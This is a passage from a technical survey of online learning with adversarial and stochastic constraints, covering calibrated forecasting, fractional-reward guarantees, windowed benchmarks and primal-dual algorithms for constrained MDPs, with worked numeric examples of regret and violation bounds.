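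*Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) removes this difficulty. In each round, the learner solves a small zero-sum game that yields its own mixed action and an imagined mixed action for Nature. It then computes its best safe response to Nature's imagined action and records the point that pair would produce. Every recorded point lies in the target set for r\*, so their average lies in the convex hull of that set. The learner chooses its real actions to keep its actual average close to the recorded one. The distance from the actual average to the hull shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds, and the learner never has to compute the hull.

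This method needs the table of rewards and costs. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz give a method that needs only the rewards and costs themselves. Their guarantee is weaker, with an average error of order T^(−1/4) after T rounds, or a total error of order T^(3/4).

#### Calibrated forecasts

A learner can also attain the convex hull by forecasting Nature's next action and playing the best safe response to the forecast, provided the forecasts are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

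To see why this is enough, group the rounds by forecast. In the rounds with a forecast of f_i, the learner plays the best safe policy for f_i. Because about a share f_i of those rounds really are rough, the learner's average cost in the group is at most about 0 and its average reward is about r\*(f_i). If the group contains a share w_i of all rounds, the learner's overall average reward is

Σ w_i r\*(f_i), which is at least the convex hull's value at Σ w_i f_i.

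The inequality holds because the hull is convex and never above r\*. Calibration also ensures that Σ w_i f_i is close to the actual share of rough rounds, so the learner attains the hull.

The learner may do better than this. If Nature alternates between calm and rough rounds, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rough is calibrated, and the learner always plays bold and earns 1 per round. A forecaster who predicted every round correctly would also be calibrated, but the learner would earn only 0.5 per round. More accurate forecasts can reduce the learner's reward because the learner satisfies the constraint separately on each group of rounds with the same forecast and does not carry slack from one group to another.

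Calibrated forecasting is possible against every sequence of outcomes if the forecaster randomises. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 how to keep the total calibration error over T rounds to order T^(2/3) when there are two possible outcomes. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) restates this as about 1/ε³ rounds for an average error of ε, or on the order of 1,000 rounds for an error of 0.1.

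The number of rounds needed grows quickly with the number of outcomes, K. In a CMDP, each possible constraint function is an outcome. With only ten state-action pairs and two possible costs for each, K is 1,024. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient method for calibrated forecasting, and the methods then available needed exponentially many rounds in K.

Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, presented the first forecaster that needs only a polynomial number of rounds for any fixed accuracy ε. Each round, it picks at random from a collection of simple forecasters, each of which predicts the frequencies seen over a recent window of a different length. It needs about K^(1/ε²) rounds, which *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) reduces to about K^(1/ε).

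For 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.5, ignoring constants, the older methods need about 10^301 rounds, Peng's needs 10^12 and the 2026 method needs 10^6. For an error of 0.1, even the 2026 method needs about 10^30. Peng also proved that no forecaster can succeed in a number of rounds polynomial in both K and 1/ε. Calibrated play is therefore practical for small games like the one above, but for a CMDP with many possible constraint functions, it mainly shows that the target can be reached in principle.

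### When only the learner affects the cost

If each action has a fixed cost that does not depend on Nature, the reward-in-hindsight is attainable. The same policies then satisfy the constraint in every round. The average reward of each of these policies is linear in Nature's frequencies, and the reward-in-hindsight is the maximum of these linear functions. It is therefore convex, as it is without a constraint, and so it equals its convex hull.

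Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one action always has cost 1 and the other always has cost 0. In each round, Nature chooses which action earns a reward of 1, and the other earns nothing. The average cost may not exceed 0.5, so the learner may play the cost-1 action at most half the time. If the zero-cost action earns the reward in a share f of the rounds, the reward-in-hindsight is the larger of f and 1/2. This function is flat up to f = 1/2 and then rises linearly, so it is convex. Nature can change the rewards but not the costs, so it cannot lead the learner into a violation that later rounds might or might not offset.

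This is why adversarial rewards do so little harm when the constraints are fixed. The same reasoning applies to stochastic constraints. The learner has to estimate their mean, but the mean is fixed, so the set of safe policies never changes.

The impossibility also doesn't arise when only Nature affects the cost. Every action then has the same cost in a given round, so either all policies satisfy the constraint and the learner can ignore it, or none do. The impossibility therefore requires costs that depend on both the learner's action and Nature's.

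### What the theorem does not rule out

Either goal is easy to achieve alone. In the bold and cautious game, a learner that always plays cautious never violates the constraint, and one that always plays bold never has positive regret. In larger problems, a learner can keep its regret low by ignoring the constraint and using any standard method for adversarial rewards.

The result also depends on the limit. Mannor and colleagues note that the reward-in-hindsight in their game may be attainable for other limits, such as −1. It is attainable at −1 if the learner plays bold until the first rough round and cautious from then on. A single rough round makes bold unsafe for the benchmark at this limit, so the benchmark then has to play cautious in every round. The learner exceeds the limit only once, by 2, and always earns at least as much as the benchmark. The reward-in-hindsight is also attainable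 at +1, because no policy can exceed that limit. For every limit strictly between −1 and +1, however, it is above its convex hull for some values of f, so no learner can attain it.

The choice of benchmark matters most for later work. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes the theorem as a result in which the benchmark is the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint over the horizon as a whole. In world A, that action is always playing risky, which breaks the limit in every episode of the first half. A benchmark that had to be safe in every episode would always play safe in both worlds and earn nothing, and a learner could match it by doing the same. The theorem also does not rule out guaranteeing a fraction of the benchmark's reward, as Stradi and colleagues do in *Beyond Slater's Condition*.

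## Which weaker goals can be met under adversarial constraints?

The impossibility theorem concerns a learner that tries to match the full reward of the average-feasible benchmark while keeping its cumulative violation sublinear. Later researchers kept the violation requirement and relaxed the reward requirement. Some ask the learner to earn only a fraction of the benchmark's reward. Others use a benchmark that must satisfy the constraint over short stretches of time, or in every episode, and may therefore earn much less.

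### A fraction of the benchmark's reward

Suppose each episode has one step, with a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost of at most 1. Let q_b be the benchmark policy and q_s the safest policy, which leaves a slack of at least ρ in every episode. The benchmark only has to be safe on average, so it may cost as much as 1 in a bad episode. A policy that plays q_b with weight α and q_s with weight 1 − α therefore has an expected cost in any episode of at most

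α − (1 − α)ρ.

This equals 0 when α = ρ/(1 + ρ). With that weight, the mixture satisfies the constraint in every episode, whatever the sequence of costs. Because rewards are never negative, it also earns at least a fraction α of the benchmark's reward. A margin of ρ = 0.5 guarantees 1/3 of that reward, and ρ = 0.1 guarantees 1/11.

In an episode of L steps, the benchmark's total cost can reach L, and the same calculation gives α = ρ/(L + ρ). With a margin of 0.5 over ten steps, α is only 1/21. Even the largest possible margin, ρ = L, gives only α = 1/2.

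The learner cannot play this mixture, because q_b is unknown until the last episode is over. But the primal-dual proof only requires comparing the learner with a fixed policy that is safe in every episode, and the mixture is such a policy. The average-feasible benchmark does not qualify, because its cost can be high in the same episodes in which the multiplier λ_t is high. The mixture's cost is never positive, so subtracting λ_t times the cost never lowers its reward, and a learner with low regret on this penalized reward gets nearly as much reward as the mixture. The learner's shortfall from a fraction α of the benchmark's reward is called the α-regret.

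The argument assumes only that q_b has a cost of at most 1 per episode. q_b therefore doesn't have to satisfy the constraint, even on average, and could be the policy with the highest reward when there is no constraint. *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023) notes this for an advertiser with a budget and a required return on investment. Using the best unconstrained policy as q_b can make the guarantee much stronger. For example, if that policy has a reward of 0.9 per episode, the average-feasible benchmark has a reward of 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, the learner can secure a third of 0.9, which equals the benchmark's full reward.

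If the designer knows that costs never exceed some M below 1, the fraction rises to ρ/(M + ρ). For example, an advertising program may be allowed to spend 0.3 per auction on average and at most 1 in any one auction. After subtracting the average limit, its cost is at most 0.7, and not bidding leaves a slack of 0.3. The fraction is therefore 0.3/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.3, compared with 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23 for a maximum cost of 1. The corresponding mixture bids as the benchmark would in 30% of auctions and does not bid in the rest.

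### How a learner earns the fraction

*A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) gave the first guarantee of this kind for general constraints. Its framework has no states. In each round, the learner picks a strategy from a set that need not be convex, and the environment picks a reward function and one or more constraint functions without knowing the learner's choice. The learner may have full or bandit feedback. It earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the average-feasible benchmark's reward, minus a term of order √T/ρ, and its cumulative violation is also of order √T/ρ.

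The algorithm has two phases. In the play phase, one learning algorithm chooses strategies to maximise reward minus weighted constraint costs, while another adjusts the weights. The weights can sum to at most 1/ρ̃, where ρ̃ is half of the designer's lower bound on the margin. The learner keeps comparing its violation so far with the amount it could still undo, ρ̃ per remaining round, plus an allowance of order √T/ρ̃. For example, if ρ̃ is 0.25 and 4,000 rounds remain, it tolerates a violation of 1,000 plus the allowance.

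If the violation exceeds this amount, the learner enters the recovery phase. It starts fresh copies of both algorithms and ignores reward for the remaining rounds, which lowers its cumulative violation by about ρ per round. By the end, the violation has fallen back to roughly the allowance.

The recovery phase may earn nothing, so the play phase has to earn enough for both. Suppose the violation is V when play stops. The penalty-setting algorithm does nearly as well as one that applied the maximum penalty throughout, which would have penalized the learner by V/ρ̃ in total. The learner's reward minus its penalties is still nearly as high as the mixture's reward, so its actual reward must exceed the mixture's by about V/ρ̃. At the switch, V is at least ρ̃ times the number of rounds left, so the surplus is at least one unit per remaining round, and the benchmark cannot earn more than that in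 the recovery phase.

The designer has to supply the lower bound on the margin ρ. Under stochastic constraints, the learner can estimate the margin in about √T rounds, but under adversarial constraints a large early margin may shrink later. The theorem also requires the lower bound to be at least 2/T^(1/4), so a margin of 0.1 requires at least 160,000 rounds and a margin of 0.01 requires at least 1.6 billion.

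Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach (2023) object in *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* that assuming a positive margin is strong, as is assuming that the learner knows it, and that the bound gives no guarantee when ρ = 0. Their method needs no positive margin when the constraint is on the running average of costs, but it restricts how the set of permitted decisions may change from round to round.

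### Is a larger fraction possible?

The harder pair of worlds that Bernasconi and colleagues constructed suggests that ρ/(1 + ρ) is close to the best possible fraction. In the first half, each play of risky adds 1 to the constraint total and each play of safe subtracts the slack, ρ. In world B, the slack nearly disappears in the second half. A learner that has to allow for this can play risky in at most a share x of the first half, where x − (1 − x)ρ = 0, so x = ρ/(1 + ρ).

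In world A, all the reward comes in the first half, when the benchmark always plays risky, so the learner earns at most ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward. Therefore, no algorithm can keep its violation sublinear on every sequence and also guarantee a larger fraction whenever the margin is ρ.

Unlike in this argument, the designer promises the algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues that the margin will last, which rules out world B. If safe keeps its slack of ρ in both worlds, the learner can play risky for up to a fraction 2ρ/(1 + ρ) of the first half and recover afterwards. With ρ = 0.5, the learner in the example can then earn at most two-thirds of the benchmark's reward, while the algorithm guarantees one-third.

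### A benchmark that balances its budget sooner

The fraction is small because the average-feasible benchmark can offset a violation at the start with slack at the end. *Cautious Regret Minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) limits how far apart the violation and the slack can be. Its K-benchmark is the best fixed action whose total cost is at most 0 over every window of K consecutive rounds. Setting K = T gives the average-feasible benchmark, and K = 1 gives a benchmark that is safe in every round.

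Suppose the safe action has no reward and no cost, while the risky action always earns 1 and its cost alternates between +1 and −1. With K = 1, the benchmark can never play risky and earns nothing. With K = 2, it can always play risky, because the two costs in each window cancel. In the two-world example, however, risky costs +1 throughout the first half, so the K-benchmark has to play safe for any K up to T/2.

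Liakopoulos and colleagues' algorithm is called COLD, for cautious online Lagrangian descent. In each round, it takes a small step that lowers V times the loss plus Q times the constraint cost, estimating both from the previous round. Q is a running total of predicted violation that falls when there is slack but never drops below zero. The designer chooses V, and a larger V puts more weight on reward. The bounds are

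regret of order KT/V + √T, and cumulative violation of order √(VT).

The window has to be shorter than the whole horizon because of KT/V, the first term of the regret bound. Q can change by only a bounded amount per round, so it is nearly constant within a window, and the benchmark's costs in that window nearly cancel when multiplied by Q. The remaining error is of order K² per window, which adds up to KT over T/K windows and becomes KT/V after dividing by the weight V. If K grows more slowly than T, the designer can choose a V with a growth rate between those of K and T that makes both regret and violation sublinear.

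The next table uses V = √(KT) and a million rounds, leaving out constants.

| Window K | Regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 33,000 | 178,000 |
| 100,000 | 317,000 | 562,000 |

With the longest window, the bound is sublinear but still allows an average violation of 0.56 per round after a million rounds, so it has little practical use.

A longer window does not always give a better benchmark, either. Liakopoulos and colleagues describe an advertiser that has a budget of 30 for three rounds and must invest the same number of units in each. A unit costs 10 in the first round, 0 in the second and 8 in the third. The advertiser can invest 1 unit per round if it may spend at most 10 in each round, and 2 units if it may spend at most 20 over any two consecutive rounds. But if it may spend at most 30 over all three, it can invest only 5/3 units per round,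 because the window now includes both expensive rounds.

### A benchmark that is safe in every round

Most later work uses K = 1. Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016) had already used this benchmark in *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* for problems such as a robot navigating unfamiliar surroundings. They proved a regret bound of order √T and a cumulative violation bound of order T^(3/4), assuming that some decision satisfies every constraint in the sequence. For several years, nobody improved the violation bound without also assuming a positive margin.

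The usual setting for these results is constrained online convex optimisation. In each round, the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set and only then sees a convex loss function f_t and a convex constraint function g_t. A CMDP with known transitions and full feedback is a special case, in which the point is an occupancy measure q, the loss is −r_t·q and the constraint function is g_t·q.

*Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024) reduced the violation bound to order √T log T while keeping regret at order √T. The result does not require a positive margin, and the bound applies to positive violation.

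#### How the method works

The learner replaces each constraint function by its positive part, g_t⁺, and keeps a running total Q_t of its positive violation, including the current round. After suitable rescaling, it takes one gradient step on the surrogate loss

f_t(x) + λ exp(λQ_t) g_t⁺(x), with λ = 1/(2√T),

and then moves to the nearest point in the convex set. The price on violation grows exponentially with past violation and never falls. Over 10,000 rounds, λ is 0.005, so the price starts at 0.005. It reaches 1 when the total violation is about 1,060 and 110 when the total is 2,000.

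The proof compares the learner with a point that is safe in every round. At such a point g_t⁺ is always 0, so its surrogate loss is just its ordinary loss. The learner's regret on the surrogate losses is at most √T times a bound on their slope, which is largest at the final price. This leads to

exp(λQ_T) − 1 + R_T ≤ λ exp(λQ_T)√T + √T.

Since λ√T = 1/2, the inequality simplifies to

R_T + ½ exp(λQ_T) ≤ √T + 1.

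The exponential is positive, so the regret is at most √T + 1. In the rescaled problem, the regret is also at least −T/2, so exp(λQ_T) is at most T + 2√T + 2. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives Q_T ≤ 2√T log(T + 2√T + 2).

The argument fails for a benchmark that is safe only on average. The positive parts of its constraint values would be nonzero in unsafe rounds, and the exponential weight could make the penalty for even a few of those rounds very large.

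Sinha and Vaze state their constants, so their bounds can be calculated. If the convex set has a diameter of 1 and the functions have slopes of at most 1, then after 10,000 rounds regret is at most 202 and positive violation is at most about 4,240. That violation bound is 0.42 per round, where the largest possible violation is 1, and it falls to about 0.06 per round after a million rounds.

#### Later improvements

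The penalty for violating constraints in this method depends on T, so the learner has to know its running time in advance or restart with a longer horizon whenever it runs out of time. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* gives algorithms that don't need a preset horizon. In *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues avoid finding the nearest point in the convex set, which can be slow for complicated sets. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) studies a learner that sees only noisy constraint values.

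*Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) reduces the violation further by accepting more regret. For smooth functions, regret is of order √T + T^β and violation is of order T^(1−β), up to smoothness and logarithmic factors. With β = 3/4 and 10,000 rounds, ignoring those factors and constants, regret is about 1,000 and violation about 10. According to its title, *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) gets violation below √T without the extra regret.

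A learner can avoid violations altogether if the rule that determines safety stays fixed and only the circumstances change. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) lets an adversary choose a context, which the learner sees before it acts. For example, a car that can measure how thick the fog is could learn once and for all which speeds are safe at each level of visibility. As with hard stochastic constraints, the learner has to start with some actions it knows are safe. If the constraint and the losses are linear, it has regret of order √T and stays safe in every round with high probability.

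### The every-episode benchmark in CMDPs

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* extends the method of Sinha and Vaze to constrained MDPs with unknown transitions. It compares the agent with the best policy whose expected cost is at most 0 in every episode.

In the formal model, rewards are drawn from a fixed distribution, while costs may change arbitrarily. The agent has bandit feedback on rewards but full feedback on costs. Full feedback is a substantial assumption. For example, a self-driving car would have to find out how dangerous every road was that day, even though it drove on only one.

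The algorithm is called OMDPD, for Optimistic Mirror Descent Primal-Dual, and each episode has four steps.

1. **Estimation:** the agent updates its reward estimates, raises each by a confidence width, and updates the range of transition probabilities that fit its observations. It does not estimate costs, since past costs need not predict future ones.
2. **Pricing:** it adds the positive part of the last episode's expected cost to a running total and sets an exponential price from that total.
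3. **A first update:** it moves its occupancy measure a small step towards higher reward and lower priced cost, staying within the set of occupancy measures that the plausible transitions allow.
4. **A second update:** it takes another step on the assumption that the next episode will resemble the last one, and plays the resulting policy.

The guess in step 4 helps when successive episodes are similar, and the regret bound still holds when they are not. Regret and positive violation are both Õ(√T), without requiring a positive margin or a known safe policy. Because the bounds do not divide by ρ, an adversary cannot make them arbitrarily large by leaving almost no slack in a single episode. If a perfect simulator supplies the transitions and a fixed reward function, the regret bound does not depend on T.

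The bounds also contain a term of order S²AL³ for S states and A actions. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, this term equals 100 million. An episode's reward is at most 10, so the regret bound is uninformative until the agent has played at least ten million episodes.

This result implies the fractional guarantee when the margin is positive. The mixture of q_b and q_s is then safe in every episode, so the every-episode benchmark earns at least as much as the mixture. An agent with low regret against that benchmark therefore secures at least ρ/(L + ρ) of the average-feasible benchmark's reward, without having to know ρ. Other CMDP algorithms reach this fraction with bandit feedback on costs.

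The paper's simulation adds little support. It has five states, three actions and 3,000 episodes of five steps. Its "adversarial" costs are independent random draws from seven values that average 0, so the constraints are stochastic by the usual definition. Because the agent chooses its policy before the draw, its positive violation should grow by at least about 0.15 per episode whatever algorithm it uses. Almost certainly, no fixed policy is safe in all 3,000 episodes. The paper nevertheless reports sublinear growth, which does not fit positive violation under the costs it describes.

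### What one bad episode can do

The fast/slow example shows how weak a fractional guarantee can be. The benchmark earns 0.6 and the margin is 0.5, so the guarantee is a third of 0.6, or 0.2 per episode, which an agent can earn by always playing slow. The mixture behind the guarantee earns 0.33, because it also collects the reward for playing slow in the other two-thirds of cases. If the safest policy's reward is known and fixed, a designer can raise the guarantee to 0.33 by measuring rewards relative to it.

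Now suppose that in one foggy episode out of 10,000, slow has a cost of 0 instead of −0.5. The average-feasible benchmark still earns almost exactly 0.6. A policy that is safe in every episode can no longer play fast at all, so the every-episode benchmark drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The margin drops to 0, so the fractional guarantee disappears.

If slow has a cost of +0.1 in that episode, no policy is safe in every episode, so the every-episode benchmark does not exist. Sinha and Vaze also study problems with no feasible point, but their learner only has to limit its constraint violation and has no reward to maximize.

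Windows make the benchmark less sensitive to a single episode. With the same cost of +0.1, the K-benchmark earns 0.43 per episode for K = 2 and 0.57 for K = 10, because ordinary episodes in the same window provide the slack that the costly episode lacks. Liakopoulos and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated advertising problem with random prices. The every-round benchmark did up to 85% worse than the average-feasible one, because a single very expensive round limits what a fixed policy can spend in all the others. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) also calls the every-round benchmark very restrictive, because it excludes strategies that balance their spending over a longer period.

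This is a good reason to prefer windows for an advertising budget. For collisions, the every-episode benchmark has a lower reward because safety requires giving some up. But if no policy is safe in the fog, the designer can't use that benchmark to judge how much reward the agent should have earned in the other 9,999 episodes.

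## Can one algorithm handle both kinds of constraint without being told which it faces?

A designer who does not know which kind of constraint the agent will face must risk either large violations or low reward. The optimistic linear program earns nearly all of the benchmark's reward under stochastic constraints, but its violation can grow in proportion to T if the costs change. Methods for adversarial constraints keep violation sublinear in T on every sequence of costs, but they may guarantee only a small fraction of the benchmark's reward, even when the costs come from one fixed distribution.

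Testing the costs first does not help much, because costs that look like independent draws in the first half of a run can change in the second. The agent must earn the full reward while the costs stay stable, and still limit its violation if they change. The three algorithms below do this for CMDPs. Researchers call them best-of-both-worlds algorithms. Some papers on unconstrained problems use the same name for methods that adapt to stochastic and adversarial rewards.

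### A policy learner and a multiplier learner

In 2024, Germano and colleagues published primal-dual gradient descent online policy search (PDGD-OPS), the first algorithm for CMDPs that handles both stochastic and adversarial constraints without being told which it faces. Like earlier primal-dual methods, it sets up a zero-sum game between a policy learner and a multiplier learner over the Lagrangian, which is the reward minus the cost weighted by the multipliers. Each episode has four steps.

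1. **Play:** the agent plays the policy given by its current occupancy measure and gets full feedback on rewards and costs.
2. **Pricing:** it gives each state-action pair a loss, which is the pair's cost times the current multiplier λ_t, minus its reward.
3. **Policy update:** it moves its occupancy measure a small step towards lower loss, then to the nearest occupancy measure that the plausible transitions allow. It divides the step size by the largest loss so far, so that high prices do not cause wild swings.
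4. **Multiplier update:** it raises λ by η times the policy's expected cost, or lowers it if that cost is negative, and keeps λ between 0 and T^(1/4). If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

Neither learner averages past costs, so if the fast action becomes more dangerous, λ starts to rise in the next episode, no matter how long the action was harmless before.

The agent runs the same algorithm under both kinds of constraint, and only the proofs differ. Under stochastic constraints, the agent sets λ_t before the environment draws G_t. The best safe policy's cost, weighted by λ_t, is therefore at most 0 on average, and the noise around that average adds up to order √T times the largest λ. This lets the proof compare the agent with the best safe policy. Under adversarial constraints, the proof instead uses the mixture of the benchmark and the safest policy, because that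 mixture satisfies the constraint in every episode.

### Why the multipliers must stay bounded

Both proofs work only if λ stays small, because the policy learner's losses include λ times the cost, and its regret is proportional to the largest loss. If λ never exceeds 10, this regret is of order 10√T. If λ reached √T, the regret could be of order T, and the bound would guarantee nothing useful.

The violation bound depends on λ in the same way. As long as λ stays below its cap, λ is at least η times the cumulative violation, so the violation is at most the final λ divided by η. With η of order 1/√T, this bound is of order λ√T.

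A designer who knew the Slater margin ρ could cap λ at a multiple of L/ρ, but Germano and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that the agent knows ρ. The cap in PDGD-OPS depends only on T, and they prove that λ never reaches this cap if ρ is large enough.

#### Low regret on every interval

Low regret over the whole run is not enough to keep λ bounded. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes and η is 0.01. For the first 5,000 episodes, fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, while slow has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −0.5. A learner that always plays fast keeps λ at 0 and earns 4,000 more reward over these episodes than one that always plays slow.

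The cost of fast then rises to +0.5. If the learner keeps playing fast, λ rises by 0.005 per episode, and fast soon becomes much worse than slow at the current λ. But the learner has a lead of 4,000 over always playing slow, so it can keep playing fast for about 1,435 episodes before its total regret against always playing slow becomes positive. By then λ is 7.2. In a run of 100 million episodes, with η reduced to 0.0001, λ could reach 64 in the same way.

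Germano and colleagues therefore require low regret on every interval of consecutive episodes. For an interval from t₁ to t₂ and any fixed policy with occupancy measure q, the interval regret is

R(t₁,t₂) = Σ ℓ_t·(q_t − q),

where ℓ_t is the vector of losses and the sum runs from t₁ to t₂. A learner has the no-interval-regret property if this is at most Õ(√T) for every interval and every q. In the example, the learner's early lead no longer counts once the interval starts at the change. If its regret on that interval may be at most √T = 100, it must stop playing fast all the time after about 416 episodes, when λ is 2.1. With 100 million episodes and the smaller η, the limit on λ is again 2.1.

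Gradient descent has this property because any two occupancy measures are at most √(2L) apart. The learner therefore starts each interval within that distance of the policy it will be compared with, regardless of what happened in earlier episodes.

#### The bound on λ

The proof that λ stays bounded is by contradiction. With one constraint, suppose λ rises above 20L²/ρ². To get there, it must have stayed above 2L/ρ for some number n of consecutive episodes. Under adversarial constraints, the rest of the argument has three steps.

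1. **The policy learner could have played the safest policy.** That policy has a slack of at least ρ in every episode, which is worth at least ρ × 2L/ρ = 2L at the current price. Since the policy learner has low regret on this interval, its total reward minus priced cost is at least 2Ln, minus an error term.
2. **The multiplier learner could have charged nothing.** The total would then have been just the reward, which is at most L per episode. Since the multiplier learner also has low regret on the interval, the total is at most Ln, plus an error term.
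3. **The interval is too long for both to hold.** Together, the first two steps imply that Ln is at most the sum of the error terms. But λ changes by at most ηL per episode, so the climb takes more than 10L/(ηρ²) episodes. Germano and colleagues choose η small enough that the error terms add up to less than Ln over an interval of that length, which is a contradiction.

Stochastic constraints add one more error term, because the safest policy's slack is ρ only on average. With m constraints, the sum of the multipliers is at most

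20mL²/ρ².

In the fast/slow example, where the margin ρ is 0.5, this bound is 80, but the multiplier that balances the two actions is 0.8. As ρ shrinks, the bound grows as 1/ρ², whereas a cap chosen with knowledge of ρ would grow as 1/ρ. In a one-step problem with ρ = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 and L/ρ is 10.

### The rates of PDGD-OPS

If 20mL²/ρ² is at most the cap of T^(1/4), the cap never matters. This gives the condition on the margin that Germano and colleagues impose:

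ρ ≥ L√(20m)/T^(1/8).

With a large enough margin, regret and cumulative violation under stochastic constraints are both at most 20mL²/ρ² times an Õ(√T) term. Under adversarial constraints, the violation bound is the same, and the agent earns at least ρ/(L + ρ) of the average-feasible benchmark's reward, minus a term of the same order as that bound.

Without the condition, the losses can be as large as the cap, so the bounds under stochastic constraints become T^(1/4) × √T = T^(3/4). These bounds hold even if no policy leaves any slack. The theorem for adversarial constraints covers only margins that meet the condition, but its proof also implies a violation of order T^(3/4) for smaller margins, as long as some policy is safe in every episode.

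The condition is very demanding. With one constraint, one step per episode and a million episodes, it requires

ρ ≥ √20/10^(6/8) ≈ 4.47/5.62 ≈ 0.8.

A one-step problem can have a margin of at most 1, so almost every action of the safest policy would need to have the lowest possible cost. Since ρ never exceeds L, a problem with one constraint needs at least 20⁴ = 160,000 episodes to meet the condition, and a problem with five constraints needs at least 100 million. Halving the margin multiplies the required number of episodes by 256, because the condition depends on T only through its eighth root.

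Even a run that meets the condition may be too short for the bound to be informative. In the fast/slow example, the condition holds from about 41 million episodes onwards. With the failure parameter δ set to 0.001, Germano and colleagues' step size gives a violation bound of about 16,000√(T ln(1000T²)). This bound falls below one unit per episode only after about 14 billion episodes, although no policy in the example can violate the constraint by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that a single method can adapt to both kinds of constraint, but it does not guarantee low violation in a run of realistic length.

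### Learning from the path alone

PDGD-OPS also needs full feedback, which few agents would have. In 2025, Stradi and colleagues presented primal-dual bandit policy search (PDB-PS), in which the agent sees rewards and costs only along its own path.

The multiplier update needs little change. The agent replaces the policy's expected cost with the total cost it observed during the episode. The observed cost is noisy but correct on average, so the errors largely cancel over many episodes.

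The policy update is harder because the agent does not observe the losses for actions it did not take. PDB-PS replaces the gradient step with three other steps.

1. **Estimating losses:** for each state-action pair on its path, the agent adds up the priced losses from that step to the end of the episode. It divides the sum by an upper estimate of the probability of visiting the pair, plus a small constant. Pairs off the path get an estimate of zero. Before doing this, it adds one plus the sum of the multipliers to each step's loss, which keeps the losses non-negative.
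2. **Encouraging exploration:** it subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss of actions that may lead to states it is unsure how often it visits. Uncertainty further along the path gets slightly more weight, by a factor of 1 + 1/L for each extra step.
3. **Updating each state separately:** it multiplies the weight of each action by exp(−η_t × (estimated loss − bonus)). It then mixes in a 1/T share of a policy that chooses all actions equally often.

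The mixing in the last step gives the policy learner low regret on every interval. Without it, an action that does badly for a long time can become too rare to recover quickly. In the earlier run of 10,000 episodes, slow is worse than fast by 0.8 per episode for 5,000 episodes. With full losses and a step size of 0.01, the probability of slow would fall to about e^(−40). If slow then became better than fast by 0.8 per episode, its probability would take another 5,000 episodes to reach one half. With the mixing, its probability settles at about 0.6% and then takes only about 550 episodes to reach one half. Stradi and colleagues believe their algorithm is the first for adversarial MDPs with bandit feedback to have low regret on every interval.

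Updating each state separately also saves computation. With 100 states, ten actions and 20 steps, PDGD-OPS must find the nearest point in a set of vectors, each with about two million entries, after every episode. PDB-PS updates about 20,000 action probabilities with a formula, and it can compute the visiting probabilities and bonuses by going through the episode's steps in order.

#### What bandit feedback costs

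The rates in T stay the same as for PDGD-OPS, and so does the fraction ρ/(L + ρ). The constants are worse. The multipliers can now add up to 112mL²/ρ² instead of 20mL²/ρ², and the condition on the margin becomes

ρ ≥ L√(112m)/T^(1/8).

For a given margin, meeting this condition takes nearly 1,000 times as many episodes. With one constraint and a margin of half the episode length, the minimum number of episodes rises from 41 million to about 40 billion. For a run of a million one-step episodes, the margin would have to be at least 1.9, which is impossible because costs cannot go below −1. In runs of that length, only the T^(3/4) guarantee can apply under stochastic constraints.

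Stradi and colleagues also compare PDB-PS with the best policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode. Against this weaker benchmark, adversarial constraints give the same rates as stochastic ones: √T times the multiplier bound if the margin meets the condition, and T^(3/4) if it does not. The agent does not need to know which benchmark is used, because the benchmark appears only in the proof. OMDPD achieves √T against the same benchmark without any condition on the margin, but it needs full feedback on costs.

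### Averaging that speeds up when violation is too high

The primal-dual methods carry a factor of 1/ρ² even if the costs are stochastic, and their violation bounds let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The optimistic linear program avoids both problems because its agent estimates the costs directly, but its plain averages respond too slowly when costs change. Bernasconi and colleagues showed in 2024 how to avoid multipliers in single-state problems, and Stradi and colleagues do the same for CMDPs in *Beyond Slater's Condition*, first released in September 2025 and revised in July 2026. Their algorithm, WC-OPS (weighted constrained optimistic policy search), uses bandit feedback and changes how the agent averages its costs.

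#### The weights

Each time the agent visits a state-action pair, it updates its cost estimate by

new ĝ = (1 − β) × old ĝ + β × observed cost, with β = (1 + Γ)/N.

N is the number of visits to the pair so far, and Γ depends on how much violation the agent has observed. After several visits, the cost observed in episode τ has the weight

w(τ) = β_τ × Π (1 − β_h),

where the product runs over all later visits h.

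If Γ is 0, every observation has the same weight, so ĝ is the ordinary mean. For example, after three visits the values of β have been 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The first cost has a weight of 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do the other two. But if N is 1,000 and Γ is 99, β is 0.1 instead of 0.001. If β stays near that value, the last 20 visits soon make up about 88% of the estimate.

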